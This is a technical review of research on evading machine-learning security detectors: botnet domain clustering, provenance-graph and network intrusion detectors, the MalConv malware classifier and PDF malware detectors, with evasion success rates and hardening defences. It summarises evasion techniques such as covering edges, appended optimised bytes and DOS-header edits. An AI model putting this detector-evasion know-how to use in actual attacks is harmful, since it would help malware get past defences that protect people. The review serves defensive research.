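At rank 35, the attacker could cut the list from 618 names to 380, have all ten machines look up every name, and make more lookups than before. By this measure, the attacker lost nothing, despite giving up 238 names. At rank 200, the attacker could keep only 60 names and lost 79% of the lookups.

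Chen and colleagues first chose rank 35 by the standard method, which is to stop where further eigenvectors add little to the overall description of the graph. Small groups contribute little to that description, so this method tends to discard the groups an attacker can hide in. The researchers then chose the rank by the attack's success rate instead, which levelled off at rank 200. This change lowered the success rate from 75% to 25%, the paper's second headline figure.

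The attack therefore gave the defender a specific setting to change and a way to choose its value. But the flaw remains, because any rank that leaves out part of the graph has a cut-off. An attacker who knows which 25% of combinations still work can use one of them, so the defence only raises that attacker's cost. A higher rank isn't always better either, since the minimum cost fell again at rank 300. The results come from a single group on a single network, and the researchers don't report how well rank 200 clusters ordinary traffic.

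They recommend node2vec as more resistant to this attack. At its usual settings, about 71% of combinations still evaded it, but many of these succeeded only by chance because the method relies on random walks. To evade it reliably, the attacker had to give up at least 0.415 of the density, which is far more than with spectral clustering at rank 35 but only slightly more than the 0.38 needed at rank 200. Shortening the random walks from 20 steps to 12 reduced the success rate from 62% to 51%, still about twice the rate for spectral clustering at rank 200. Judging by these figures, choosing the rank carefully matters about as much as choosing the method.

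Community discovery should resist the small-community attack because it keeps small groups separate instead of discarding them. Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to give each infected machine its own name-generating algorithm, which would make the machines very hard to manage. They considered this burden so great that they didn't run the experiment. But community discovery is still vulnerable to the noise attack, and they expect defenders to prefer the other two methods, which produce cleaner clusters.

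### Can an optimiser work around global features?

Global features make gradient attacks harder but don't rule them out. *Multi-Instance Adversarial Attack on GNN-Based Malicious Domain Detection* (Nazzal, Khalil and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on a graph neural network that classifies domains partly by their connections to other domains. The attacker knows only its own domains and addresses. It queries the detector about some domains, trains a substitute model on the results, and runs an optimiser on that model using a rough guess at the attacker's own part of the graph.

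The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. Nazzal and colleagues argue that seeing the rest of the graph would add little, because an attacker's domains are more densely connected to each other than to anyone else's. A global feature can therefore depend mostly on data the attacker controls. The attack targeted a trained classifier, so the result doesn't show that the same approach would work against a clustering system like Pleiades.

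Designing the optimiser also required some knowledge of the detector's design. When the researchers used an existing method to hide one domain at a time, the changes caused the detector to flag some of that domain's harmless neighbours, so they wrote a new objective that also keeps the neighbours from being flagged.

*Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (2019) provides further evidence that attacks of this kind can also work against methods they weren't designed for. The paper reports that edges added and deleted to mislead one method of spreading labels through a graph also mislead other such methods and graph neural networks. It attributes this to their shared reliance on the graph's structure.

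### Guarantees for graph clustering

Tuning a parameter against a known attack doesn't guarantee protection against other attacks. *Certified Robustness of Community Detection against Adversarial Structural Perturbation via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attacker's method. The defence makes many noisy copies of the graph. In each copy, every pair of nodes keeps its status, connected or unconnected, with probability $\beta$ and otherwise switches. It then clusters each copy and decides by majority vote whether a chosen set of nodes belongs together.

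If the vote is clear enough, no attacker can reverse it by adding or removing up to $L$ edges, where $L$ depends on $\beta$ and the size of the majority. The calculation works for any clustering method. Jia and colleagues also prove that, with this kind of noise, nobody can guarantee a larger $L$ without further assumptions about the method. To get a stronger guarantee, a defender therefore has to use knowledge of how the particular detector clusters.

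The attacks on Pleiades would be hard to cover with such a guarantee. Reducing the Suppobox group to 60 names means removing at least 2,300 edges, but *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) says that certified defences for graph models still cover only "modest budgets" of changes. Jia and colleagues' guarantee also assumes a fixed set of nodes, and targeted noise injection can add new ones.

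## Can generic methods expose the same flaws?

The attacks on StreamSpot and Pleiades began with people studying how each detector worked. Attacks that use a generic optimiser skip this step. Goyal and colleagues tried one generic method against StreamSpot. It failed, and they took this as support for their own approach. Generic methods did better in other experiments, on network detectors and on a malware detector that reads raw bytes.

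### A reinforcement-learning attack on StreamSpot

Goyal and colleagues surveyed twelve published attacks on graph classifiers and judged only one of them usable. They ruled out eight that target models for classifying single nodes, because they knew of no provenance-graph detector that works this way. Two more follow gradients through a graph neural network, which most of the detectors they surveyed lack. They also rejected targeted noise injection, Chen and colleagues' attack on Pleiades, because it works on graphs whose edges only link nodes of two different types, such as hosts and domain names.

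The remaining method, RL-S2V, uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. It adds $m$ edges to a graph one at a time, submits the result to the detector, and uses the classification to update its estimate of which additions are worth making. It doesn't need gradients or information about the detector's internals.

The researchers chose StreamSpot as the target because it evaluates graphs quickly. To make evasion easier, they trained it on all five harmless activities in its dataset and used RL-S2V to disguise only one attack graph. They tried five values of $m$, allowing seven days for each on a server with 64 GB of memory.

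Memory was the first obstacle. RL-S2V learns from stored copies of earlier states and keeps 50,000 by default. With 100,000 added edges, these copies would take up about 10,000 GB, so the researchers reduced the number of stored states until they fit in memory.

| Edges added per attempt | Stored states | Time per attempt | Attempts in seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 0.2 seconds | 3,024,000 |
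| 100 | 5,000 | 3 seconds | 201,600 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 30 seconds | 20,160 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 270 seconds | 2,240 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 seconds | 604 |

No attempt evaded StreamSpot. Larger changes moved the graph slightly closer to the benign clusters, but RL-S2V found no pattern it could build on.

The size of the search space helps to explain why. In a hypothetical graph of 1,000 nodes, a new directed edge can go in $N = 999{,}000$ places. For small $m$, the number of ways to add $m$ edges is about

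$$\frac{N^m}{m!}$$

Three million attempts are enough to try one edge in every possible place three times. With two edges, there are about 500 billion combinations. With 100,000 edges, RL-S2V received 604 verdicts in a week, and each verdict was a single response to all 100,000 choices, so it didn't show which ones had helped.

Goyal and colleagues' own attack avoids this search. It copies benign activity in batches, so the attacker only has to find how many batches to add. One attempt took less than 2 seconds, compared with about 17 minutes for RL-S2V at 100,000 edges. These times are not quite comparable, because the 17 minutes include running the detector. The 2 seconds exclude that, as well as the time the researchers spent working out how StreamSpot encodes a graph.

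### How much one failed method can prove

The experiment shows only that RL-S2V could not evade StreamSpot on this hardware within a week, not that generic methods in general can't.

RL-S2V's developers had tested it only on changes of a single edge. When Goyal and colleagues asked them for a better configuration, the developers replied that RL-S2V was unlikely to succeed at this task. Its largest budget was also too small for a fair comparison. RL-S2V could add up to 100,000 edges, but in the same test the researchers' own tailored attack succeeded only above 125,000.

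RL-S2V can't handle labels on edges, so the researchers also had to reduce every system call to an unlabelled flow of information between two nodes. StreamSpot normally uses these labels to tell substructures apart, and it is hard to say whether removing them made evasion easier or harder.

They could have tried the two gradient-based attacks in their survey on the graph autoencoder they had built, since those attacks require a graph neural network and the autoencoder is one. Instead, they compared their approach only with RL-S2V and only on StreamSpot. They acknowledge that more training, larger changes or tools with access to the model might do better.

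They excluded the eight attacks on node classifiers for lack of a suitable target. That reason has since weakened, because newer provenance detectors judge individual nodes. *OCR-APT* (2025), for example, uses a graph neural network to look for anomalous nodes and subgraphs. The attacks may still need adapting for an anomaly detector.

Whether an attack is "domain-general" also depends on the detector it targets. Goyal and colleagues apply the label to targeted noise injection, which comes from outside provenance analysis but is detector-specific when used against Pleiades.

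### Hiding an attack with a few extra connections

The strongest evidence for generic methods comes from network intrusion detectors. In *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Zhao and Hassan (2026) built GIDS-Eval, a framework that divides these detectors into six stages, from extracting features to training the model. A tester can replace one stage without changing the others. They put five published detectors into the framework and tested three of them, Argus, Euler and VGRNN, with a gradient-based attack.

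In these detectors, nodes are hosts and edges are connections or logins between them. A graph encoder represents each host as a vector that depends on its neighbours, and the detector then scores individual edges. To hide a suspicious edge, an attacker can insert harmless-looking edges near it, which Zhao and Hassan call covering edges. The optimiser uses the detector's gradients to choose which edges to insert. It succeeds when the detector flags neither the attack edge nor any of the inserted ones.

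Xu, Hao and colleagues (2023) designed the attack for a different security problem. In *How to Cover up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records*, the target is a system that looks for hospital staff who open patient records without good reason. According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), the access logs form a graph that links staff to patient information. A nurse or doctor who wants to see one particular record first opens others, chosen so that neither these accesses nor the target access looks unusual. The attacker has full access to the model and knows all or part of the logs.

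So the covering-edge attack uses some security knowledge, but it does not derive from the designs of Argus, Euler or VGRNN. It is much more generic than Goyal and colleagues' attacks on provenance detectors.

Zhao and Hassan used four datasets. LANL contains login records and network flows with real activity by a team of professional testers. OpTC comes from a simulated company network, CI-2017 from a laboratory with scripted attacks, and Campus from a large gateway into which other researchers had injected attacks. For each pair of detector and dataset, they counted only the attack edges that the detector had flagged before the attack. If $F$ is the set of flagged attack edges, the success rate with a budget of $K$ covering edges is

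$$\mathrm{ASR}(K) = \frac{|\{e \in F : e \text{ can be hidden with at most } K \text{ covering edges}\}|}{|F|}$$

Four of the twelve pairs flagged no attack edges, so there was nothing to hide. The table shows the other eight.

| Detector | Dataset | Flagged attack edges | Hidden with 2 covering edges | Budget that hides all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argus | LANL | 352 | 100% | 2 |
| VGRNN | LANL | 371 | 100% | 2 |
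| VGRNN | CI-2017 | 3 | 100% | 2 |
| Euler | LANL | 407 | 94.8% | 5 |
| Euler | OpTC | 1,059 | 31.7% | 10 |
| Argus | OpTC | 1,053 | 14.2% | 20 |
| VGRNN | OpTC | 96 | 12.5% | more than 50 |
| Argus | CI-2017 | 145 | 0% | more than 50 |

Two covering edges per attack edge hid everything in three pairs, and twenty or fewer did so in six. Hiding all 352 edges that Argus flagged on LANL could therefore take as many as 704 insertions. That is still very few among millions of ordinary events, and far fewer than the tens of thousands of edges that Goyal and colleagues added to evade StreamSpot and Unicorn.

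Some of these results are weaker than they look. The VGRNN result on CI-2017 is based on only three edges. The researchers also dropped candidates for which they could insert no covering edge. This removed only two to eight candidates per detector on LANL, but 126 for VGRNN on OpTC, leaving 96. VGRNN was also a poor detector on LANL even before the attack. With its own preprocessing, its average precision, a measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above normal events, was about 0.003, where 1 is perfect, so an analyst would already have had trouble finding the real alarms.

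The attacker in these tests also knows the model completely. Zhao and Hassan point out that an intruder can insert an edge just by making an ordinary-looking connection from a machine they already control, but choosing the right edge requires gradients. They therefore describe the budgets as an upper bound on how easy evasion can be. An intruder without access to the model would have to build a substitute. Another research group had already evaded a detector on LANL without such access, which suggests this is possible.

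The results for Argus are hard to explain. With two covering edges, it missed every edge it had previously flagged on LANL, but with fifty it still missed none on CI-2017. Zhao and Hassan conclude that robustness depends on the dataset as well as the detector. A success rate of zero at every budget may also be a sign of gradient masking, described earlier, in which the gradients give the optimiser no useful direction.

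### Is the graph encoder to blame?

An encoder could make this attack possible. Suppose a detector represents a host $u$ by $h_u$, the average of the feature vectors of all the machines $u$ contacts. It scores a connection to machine $v$ by the product $h_u \cdot x_v$, where $x_v$ is the feature vector of $v$. It raises an alarm if the score is below 0.35, because the connection then looks unusual for $u$.

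Host $u$ contacts four ordinary machines with features $(1, 0)$ and the attacker's target with features $(0, 1)$. The average of these features is $(0.8, 0.2)$, so the connection to the target scores 0.2 and the detector raises an alarm. The attacker then contacts two harmless machines with features $(0.6, 0.8)$, which partly resemble both the ordinary machines and the target. The average becomes about $(0.74, 0.37)$. The connection to the target now scores 0.37 and passes, and the connections to the two harmless machines score 0.74 and pass easily.

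This attack works because the score of one connection depends on the host's other connections. If the detector scored the target connection using only the history of that pair of machines, the two extra contacts would not change its score. The averaging resembles the dilution flaw in *PhantomCall*, except that a host may have few neighbours, so a few well-chosen additions can be enough.

Zhao and Hassan drew a similar conclusion by building GIDS-Lite, a detector without a graph encoder. It describes each connection with 296 numbers covering the identities of the two hosts, statistics such as how many neighbours each has, and the history of contact between them. It then applies principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data with a few linear patterns. GIDS-Lite keeps 12 patterns and raises an alarm when they reproduce a connection's numbers too poorly.

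Under a shared protocol, GIDS-Lite had the highest average precision of the six detectors on two of the four datasets, so detection doesn't always require an encoder. The covering-edge attack couldn't run against GIDS-Lite, which has no graph encoder for gradients to pass through. Zhao and Hassan conclude that the encoder adds a way in for attackers that the simpler detector doesn't have.

This comparison shows where the attack applies, but it doesn't show the same attack succeeding on one version and failing on another. GIDS-Lite still uses neighbour counts and similar statistics, which new connections also change. An attacker could look for useful insertions by trial and error, without gradients. The comparison with the other detectors is also confounded, because each detector used its own preprocessing during the attack. When Zhao and Hassan gave all the detectors the same preprocessing,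 VGRNN's average precision on LANL rose from 0.002 to 0.620. Because preprocessing can have such a large effect, a difference in robustness between two detectors may have little to do with their encoders.

They did attack GIDS-Lite in another way, and that test comes closer to a diagnosis. They computed the smallest change to a connection's features that would stop the alarm. If $r$ is the part of the feature vector that the 12 patterns fail to reproduce, and the detector raises an alarm when its length exceeds $\tau$, the smallest change in straight-line distance has length

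$$\|r\| - \tau$$

because the attacker can shrink $r$ directly. On CI-2017 and OpTC, the datasets where GIDS-Lite detected attacks best, the median change was 1.8 and 1.9 units, where one unit is a feature's standard deviation in the training data. On Campus it was 12.4. A budget of two units removed 78 percentage points of recall (the share of attacks caught) on CI-2017 but only one point on Campus.

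They then let the attacker change only the eight numbers that describe the pair's history. The median cost of evasion rose to 7.7 units on CI-2017 and 4.7 on OpTC. On Campus, 98% of the flagged edges could not evade detection at any cost, because the rest of $r$ lay in features the attacker could no longer change. The earlier low-cost evasions had therefore depended on changing how the detector represents the two hosts.

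Like PGD, the optimiser here is generic and does not account for whether its changes are realistic. Most of a host's representation is a fixed random vector assigned to its identity, which an intruder can change only by working from a different machine. Comparing the two runs still shows which features the detector relies on. But neither run isolates the neighbour statistics, which an intruder could influence just by making more connections.

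### Tracing a malware model's decisions to the file header

Researchers can also use gradients to explain a model before anyone attacks it. In *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018), a gradient attack had already evaded MalConv, the neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, by adding optimised bytes to malware without otherwise changing it. According to *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2019), nobody had clearly explained why such a small addition worked.

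Demetrio and colleagues looked for the reason with a method called integrated gradients, which divides a model's score among its inputs. It compares the input $x$ with a neutral baseline $x'$ and adds up the gradient along the straight line between them:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The results for all inputs add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so each one is that input's share of the difference. For a linear model, the share is the input's weight times the change in that input.

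The choice of baseline affects the result. The researchers rejected a file full of zero bytes because MalConv gave it a 20% probability of being malware. They used an empty file instead, which produced no response. Because MalConv turns each byte into eight numbers, they averaged the shares of those eight numbers to get one value per byte, then added up the values for each part of the file.

The parts of the header that describe the program to Windows contributed most. MalConv also gave weight to bytes in the DOS header, a remnant of an older operating system. Modern Windows reads only two values there, so the other bytes cannot make a program malicious. The paper's results show that the code section had a large impact too, although its summary claims that MalConv learned nothing meaningful from the code and data sections.

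To test the finding, the researchers used the same optimisation strategy as *Adversarial Malware Binaries* but let it change only the 58 unused bytes of the DOS header. Of 60 malware samples, 52 evaded MalConv. The optimiser was no more specialised than before, but because it could change only these bytes, its success showed that bytes with no function were enough to reverse MalConv's classification.

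The researchers didn't let the optimiser change 58 bytes elsewhere in the file, so the experiment doesn't show that the header is more vulnerable than other parts of the file. It also doesn't settle whether the flaw lies in MalConv's design or in one trained model. Demetrio and colleagues suggest that MalConv may have learned a misleading correlation from its training data. But feeding the network bytes that Windows ignores is a design decision, and they note that a defender could easily replace a tampered DOS header with a normal one.

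### Separating architecture from training

Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, attacked the same architecture but with more comparisons. MalConv divides a file of up to 2 MB into windows of 500 bytes and applies 128 filters to each window. It then keeps only the highest value that each filter produces anywhere in the file, a step called max pooling. If $a_j(w_i)$ is the response of filter $j$ to window $i$, the model keeps

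$$z_j = \max_i a_j(w_i)$$

At most 128 of about 4,200 windows can therefore affect the verdict, and the model doesn't record where in the file they were. Suciu and colleagues identify this missing positional information as a weakness because content at the end of a file, outside the program itself, can replace the program's features.

They appended three kinds of bytes to 400 malware files: random bytes, bytes copied from the beginning of benign files, and bytes chosen by a version of FGSM. They repeated the tests on three copies of MalConv trained on different amounts of data. The table shows the share of files that evaded detection with 10,000 added bytes.

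| Training data | Random bytes | Copied benign bytes | Optimised bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,598 files | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| EMBER, 900,000 files | 0% | 2% | 33% |
| 12.5 million files | 0% | 1% | 71% |

The random-byte control rules out file length as the explanation and distinguishes this flaw from dilution. In a detector that averages, added material reduces the weight of everything already there. Under max pooling, an added window changes $z_j$ only if it produces a higher value than every existing window, so ordinary filler has no effect. Because added windows can never lower a filter's value, the attack must work by raising values that the model associates with benign files.

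The results with copied benign bytes fit this explanation less well. If position doesn't matter and headers strongly influence the classification, a benign header at the end of a file should help the attacker, but it hardly helped against the two better-trained models. This may be because the copied header rarely lined up with MalConv's 500-byte windows.

The three models share an architecture, yet the optimised attack succeeded on 1%, 33% and 71% of files, so architecture alone doesn't determine the success rate. Suciu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more data learns more about byte sequences, which makes a single gradient step more informative. A tester who attacked only the smallest model would have concluded that MalConv resists this attack, although that model was by far the worst at detecting ordinary malware.

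They also altered unused gaps inside the files instead of adding bytes at the end. Changing about 1,000 bytes in these gaps got 27% of files past the model trained on the most data, compared with about 20% for the same number of appended bytes. They attribute the difference to the model's wide windows. An altered byte inside the file shares its window with original content that the optimiser can use, while an appended byte needs a new window around it.

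When Suciu and colleagues took files that had evaded either the EMBER model or the one trained on 12.5 million files and tested them on the other, at most 2 out of 400 evaded it. This supports Goyal and colleagues' claim that an adversarial example doesn't by itself provide a general strategy. The same attack method worked on both models and exploited the same pooling step. Suciu and colleagues' explanation applied to both because they had connected it to the architecture.

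### When an optimiser's success is a diagnosis

In the more informative of these experiments, the researchers restricted the optimiser to one part of the input or compared its results across versions of a detector. Ideally they would do both. If $S(A, D)$ is the success rate of attack $A$ on detector $D$, and $D_{-c}$ is the same detector without component $c$, the relevant quantity is

$$S(A, D) - S(A, D_{-c})$$

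A large difference between the attack's results with and without the component suggests that the attack depends on it, provided that nothing else changed and the attack can run properly on both versions. Restricting what the optimiser can change makes the result easier to interpret, because an unrestricted attack may succeed in another way once the component is removed.

| Experiment | Where the optimiser could make changes | What the researchers compared |
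|---|---|---|
| RL-S2V on StreamSpot | edges anywhere in the graph | different numbers of added edges |
| Covering edges on network detectors | edges around one attack edge | a detector without an encoder, on which the attack couldn't run |
| Feature changes on GIDS-Lite | all features, then only the pair's history | the same detector with fewer features open to attack |
| Header attack on MalConv | 58 unused bytes | no second location or model |
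| Appended bytes on MalConv | the end of the file | random and copied bytes, and three training sets |

None of these experiments removed the suspected component and repeated the attack. Suciu and colleagues, for instance, didn't test a version of MalConv that records position. *PhantomCall* controlled the attack better by comparing results with and without dummy functions, but it also kept the detector's averaging step.

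Comparing versions of a detector matters because a design change can make it more or less vulnerable to the same attack. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reports the same attack, with up to 10,000 bytes of optimised content, against several versions of MalConv. Detection by the ordinary version fell from 94.2% to 85.0%. With a smoothing defence, detection fell only from 96.8% to 95.8% in one version, but from 97.8% to 73.8% in another. Testing only one of the smoothed versions could therefore have suggested either that smoothing helps or that it makes the detector more vulnerable.

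Generic optimisers can therefore help expose design flaws, which is more than Goyal and colleagues' experiment suggests. But someone still has to choose the component, restrict the changes and build the comparison, which takes much the same knowledge as designing a detector-specific attack. The optimiser then saves them from constructing each evasion by hand. Goyal and colleagues' narrower complaint about applying existing methods blindly still holds.

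### What a robustness test should report

Zhao and Hassan found that the developers of all the detectors they studied had evaluated them only on traffic without an adapting attacker. They recommend covering-edge tests for any detector whose scores use graph structure. Test reports should describe what the attacker knows and can do, give the success rate at increasing budgets, and state the smallest budget that hides everything. Testing only one budget can be misleading. Argus on OpTC looked fairly robust at two covering edges, where it lost 14.2% of its flagged edges, but it lost 97.7% at ten.

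An evaluation should also report how many attack edges the detector flagged before the evasion attack. On CI-2017, VGRNN flagged 3 of 119, so it had already missed 97% of them. Counting every edge left unflagged after the evasion attack as a success would wrongly attribute those earlier misses to the optimiser.

That number depends on the alarm threshold, which can vary by chance because Argus and Euler set theirs from a random sample of earlier events. Over ten random samples on Campus, the share of attacks that Euler caught varied by 70.4 percentage points. In the covering-edge test, Euler flagged no attack edges on Campus, so there was no success rate to report, but with a different sample it might have flagged many. Zhao and Hassan advise developers to set the threshold by a stated rule or, if they must use random samples, to report how much the results vary.

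They also suggest testing with replayed traffic, in which an attacker reuses recorded benign flows to carry malicious activity. Features such as the amount of data sent then match normal traffic, so a detector can detect the attack only from which machines communicate and how often. The test needs no optimiser and would show whether a detector depends on flow features alone.

Zhao and Hassan want evaluators to report when an attack can't run against a detector, and not to count that as evidence of robustness. They could not run the covering-edge attack on Pikachu or Anomal-E, the other two published detectors in their framework, because the released code had no suitable path for the gradients. A table listing only successful evasions would have made both detectors look as if they had withstood the attack.

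## Does training on generic adversarial examples protect against realistic attacks?

In adversarial hardening, defenders train a detector on adversarial examples with the correct labels so that it learns to recognise disguised malicious inputs. Generic examples are appealing because an optimiser can produce them quickly, while producing a realistic one may require editing a program and running it in a sandbox each time. If generic examples protected a detector against realistic attacks, defenders could fix the detector's weaknesses without identifying them.

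### The min-max objective

Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the usual training objective as a min-max problem. For $N$ training examples, it is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\delta_i\in S}\; L_{\theta}(x_i+\delta_i,\; y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the features and correct label of example $i$, $L_{\theta}$ for the model's loss and $S$ for the set of permitted changes $\delta_i$. The inner maximisation is an attack that searches for the permitted change to each example that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. Training alternates between the two because each adjustment alters which changes raise the loss most.

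The attack used in training determines what the detector learns to resist. As with the worst-case bound described earlier, training guarantees full protection only if $S$ includes everything a realistic attacker could do and the trained detector makes no errors within it. In practice, a cap on distance often excludes realistic attacks that change many features at once, and the optimiser finds only some of the damaging changes inside the cap. Making $S$ much larger doesn't solve the problem, because $S$ may then include vectors identical to those of benign files, and no detector can give the same vector two different labels.

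Engineers approximate the objective in several ways. Adversarial training generates new adversarial examples throughout training and takes 8 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary training of a neural network. In adversarial retraining, which is simpler, the defender attacks a finished model, adds the resulting examples to the training data and trains again. Adversarial fine-tuning starts with ordinary data and finishes with only adversarial examples.

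### Hardening four PDF detectors

A malicious PDF hides harmful code, often JavaScript. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) hardened four detectors of such files and then attacked the detectors with real documents.

Two of the detectors use the document's structure, which they represent as a tree of references between the objects in the PDF. SL2013 records which of 6,087 common paths through the tree occur in a file, such as the path from the document's opening action to a script. Hidost, its successor, merges paths with similar meanings and keeps 961 features. The other two detectors are versions of PDFRate, which uses 135 features of the content and metadata, such as the file size and the number of times certain keywords occur. One version uses the value of each feature, and the other records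 only whether the value is zero. All four detectors are support vector machines.

For the realistic attack, the researchers used EvadeML, a genetic algorithm that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a PDF. It sees the detector's score and runs each variant in a sandbox to check that the document still behaves maliciously. Their generic attack starts from a malicious vector $x_M$ and looks for a vector $x$ that minimises

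$$f(x) + \lambda \sum_i (x_i - x_{M,i})^2$$

where $f$ is the detector's malicious score and $\lambda$ sets the cost of each change. It adjusts one randomly chosen feature at a time until no change helps, and repeats the search from several starting points. Nothing in it depends on how a PDF works.

Tong and colleagues hardened the detectors in rounds. In each round, they attacked the current version, added the evading vectors to the training data and retrained. For comparison, they did the same with EvadeML, using 40 malicious files. They then ran EvadeML on 100 other malicious files. The table shows the share of these files for which EvadeML failed to evade the detector. The fourth column gives results for a modified generic attack, which the next part explains.

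| Detector | No hardening | Generic examples | Generic, with conserved features fixed | EvadeML's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate (numbers) | 2% | 100% | not applicable | 96% |
| PDFRate (yes or no) | 100% | 100% | 100% | not needed |

Training on generic adversarial examples fully protected the content-based detectors against EvadeML, but EvadeML still evaded the structure-based ones on 30% to 38% of files. Replacing PDFRate's numeric features with binary ones worked as well as this training and also raised robustness from 2% to 100%, without using any adversarial examples.

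Training on generic adversarial examples made Hidost and both versions of PDFRate worse at catching ordinary malware at very low false-alarm rates. Training on EvadeML's examples reduced ordinary performance much less. The evasion tests used a fixed score threshold, so some of the gain in robustness may come from hardened detectors being more likely to flag any file.

### Holding conserved features fixed

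Tong and colleagues then added a little information about PDF malware to the generic attack. They define a conserved feature as one that an attacker cannot change on its own without breaking the malicious function. In SL2013, for example, the path to the script that launches the attack is conserved. The path to the document's pages is also conserved, because removing it can break the script.

To find these features, they deleted the objects in a malicious PDF one at a time and ran each resulting file in a sandbox. If the malicious behaviour continued, the corresponding feature was not conserved. If it stopped, they restored the original file and replaced the object with one from a benign document. They counted a feature as conserved only if the replacement also stopped the malicious behaviour.

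The conserved features varied between malicious files, so the researchers dropped a feature if the files in which it was not conserved outnumbered those in which it was by at least three to one. They also dropped any features that depended on it. This left eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for the yes-or-no version of PDFRate.

Ordinary statistics would not have found the conserved features. When the researchers trained a version of SL2013 that could keep only eight features, only three of those it kept were conserved. It had to keep 510 features to include all eight conserved ones. A feature such as whether the document names an author can help distinguish current malware from benign files and still be easy to change. Conversely, a feature that an attack needs may also appear in benign documents.

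The modified attack minimises the same quantity as before, but with the constraint $x_i = x_{M,i}$ for every conserved feature $i$. Training on the resulting examples raised robustness from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost. The classifiers also lost less ordinary accuracy than they had with generic hardening.

Training against a more restricted attacker produces a stronger detector, probably because the unrestricted attack generates misleading training data. Suppose a malicious document contains a script trigger that most benign documents lack. The optimiser can lower the score by deleting the trigger, which leaves the feature vector of a harmless document, but the training data still label that vector malicious. The detector then learns to give the trigger less weight and to flag more documents without one. If the trigger is held fixed, every adversarial example still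 contains it, and the detector learns to rely less on the other features, which an attacker can change.

Conserved features are not enough by themselves. A version of SL2013 that used only the eight conserved features resisted EvadeML on all 100 files, but on ordinary data it missed 11% of malicious documents at a setting that wrongly flagged 4% of benign ones.

The choice of conserved features also matters. An expert might have picked only those that involve JavaScript. Fixing just these raised SL2013 to 100%, compared with 87% for the full set, but Hidost reached only 53%, compared with 70% when no features were fixed. A defender therefore can't assume that a partial list will help. Making the full list requires a sandbox and some working malware, but not a complete realistic attack.

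### Botnets, Windows malware and text

Dyrmishi and colleagues used the attacks described at the start of this reference to test, in three domains, whether training on unrealistic examples protects against realistic attacks. They used PGD to harden a neural network that detects botnet traffic, then attacked it with FENCE. They retrained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on altered Windows malware and attacked it with AIMED. They also fine-tuned a language model on DeepWordBug's misspellings and attacked it with TextFooler and PWWS, which substitute synonyms.

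The table shows robust accuracy, the share of realistic adversarial examples that the model classified correctly. The text results are for TextFooler, and the unrealistic examples for Windows malware come from PGD.

| Task | No hardening | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Virut) | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Rbot) | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
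| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

The Neris result is the strongest evidence in favour of generic hardening. FENCE had evaded the original detector every time, but training on PGD examples stopped it completely, even though none of those examples obeyed the known constraints on traffic features. Ordinary performance barely changed. The area under the ROC curve, which is 100 for a perfect detector and 50 for guessing, fell from 97.5 to 97.3. The Rbot result is weaker evidence because that detector scored only 63.5 even before hardening. The paper's discussion gives the botnet robustness as 99.7% instead of 100%, a difference too small to matter here.

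For Windows malware, training on PGD examples made almost no difference. Training on MoEvA2 examples did no better, at 75.8% with an expert's rules about valid features and 75.4% without them. All of the MoEvA2 examples obeyed the rules in the first case and only 2% did in the second, so violations of the written rules don't explain why the training helped so little.

PGD needs gradients, which a random forest doesn't have, so the researchers generated the PGD examples with a neural network trained on the same data. Some of PGD's failure may come from the mismatch between the two models. The mismatch can't explain why MoEvA2 also failed, since MoEvA2 doesn't need gradients.

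The text results are better evidence about the effect of realism than about generic attacks. DeepWordBug was designed for text, yet training on its misspellings protected the model much less than training on TextFooler's synonyms. Training on TextFooler also protected the model against PWWS, an attack not used in that training. On offensive tweets, for example, it raised robust accuracy against PWWS from 18.5% to 45.0%, while training on misspellings raised it to 28.0%.

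Dyrmishi and colleagues raised the number of unrealistic examples for Windows malware from 1,500 to 6,000, and extended the fine-tuning on misspellings from 5 passes through the data to 20. Neither change brought the models closer to the results of training on realistic examples. The researchers conclude that if unrealistic examples don't help in small numbers, no larger number will. A fourfold increase can't prove that, but the malware results showed no sign of a benefit emerging as the number grew.

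The main argument for using unrealistic examples is that they are faster to produce. The realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to produce one example.

| Task | Unrealistic attack | Realistic attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug, 0.15 seconds | PWWS, 0.57 seconds | 3.8 |
| Text | DeepWordBug, 0.15 seconds | TextFooler, 0.7 seconds | 4.7 |
| Botnet traffic | PGD, 0.12 seconds | FENCE, 0.95 seconds | 7.9 |
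| Windows malware | PGD, 0.002 seconds | AIMED, 45.3 seconds | 22,650 |

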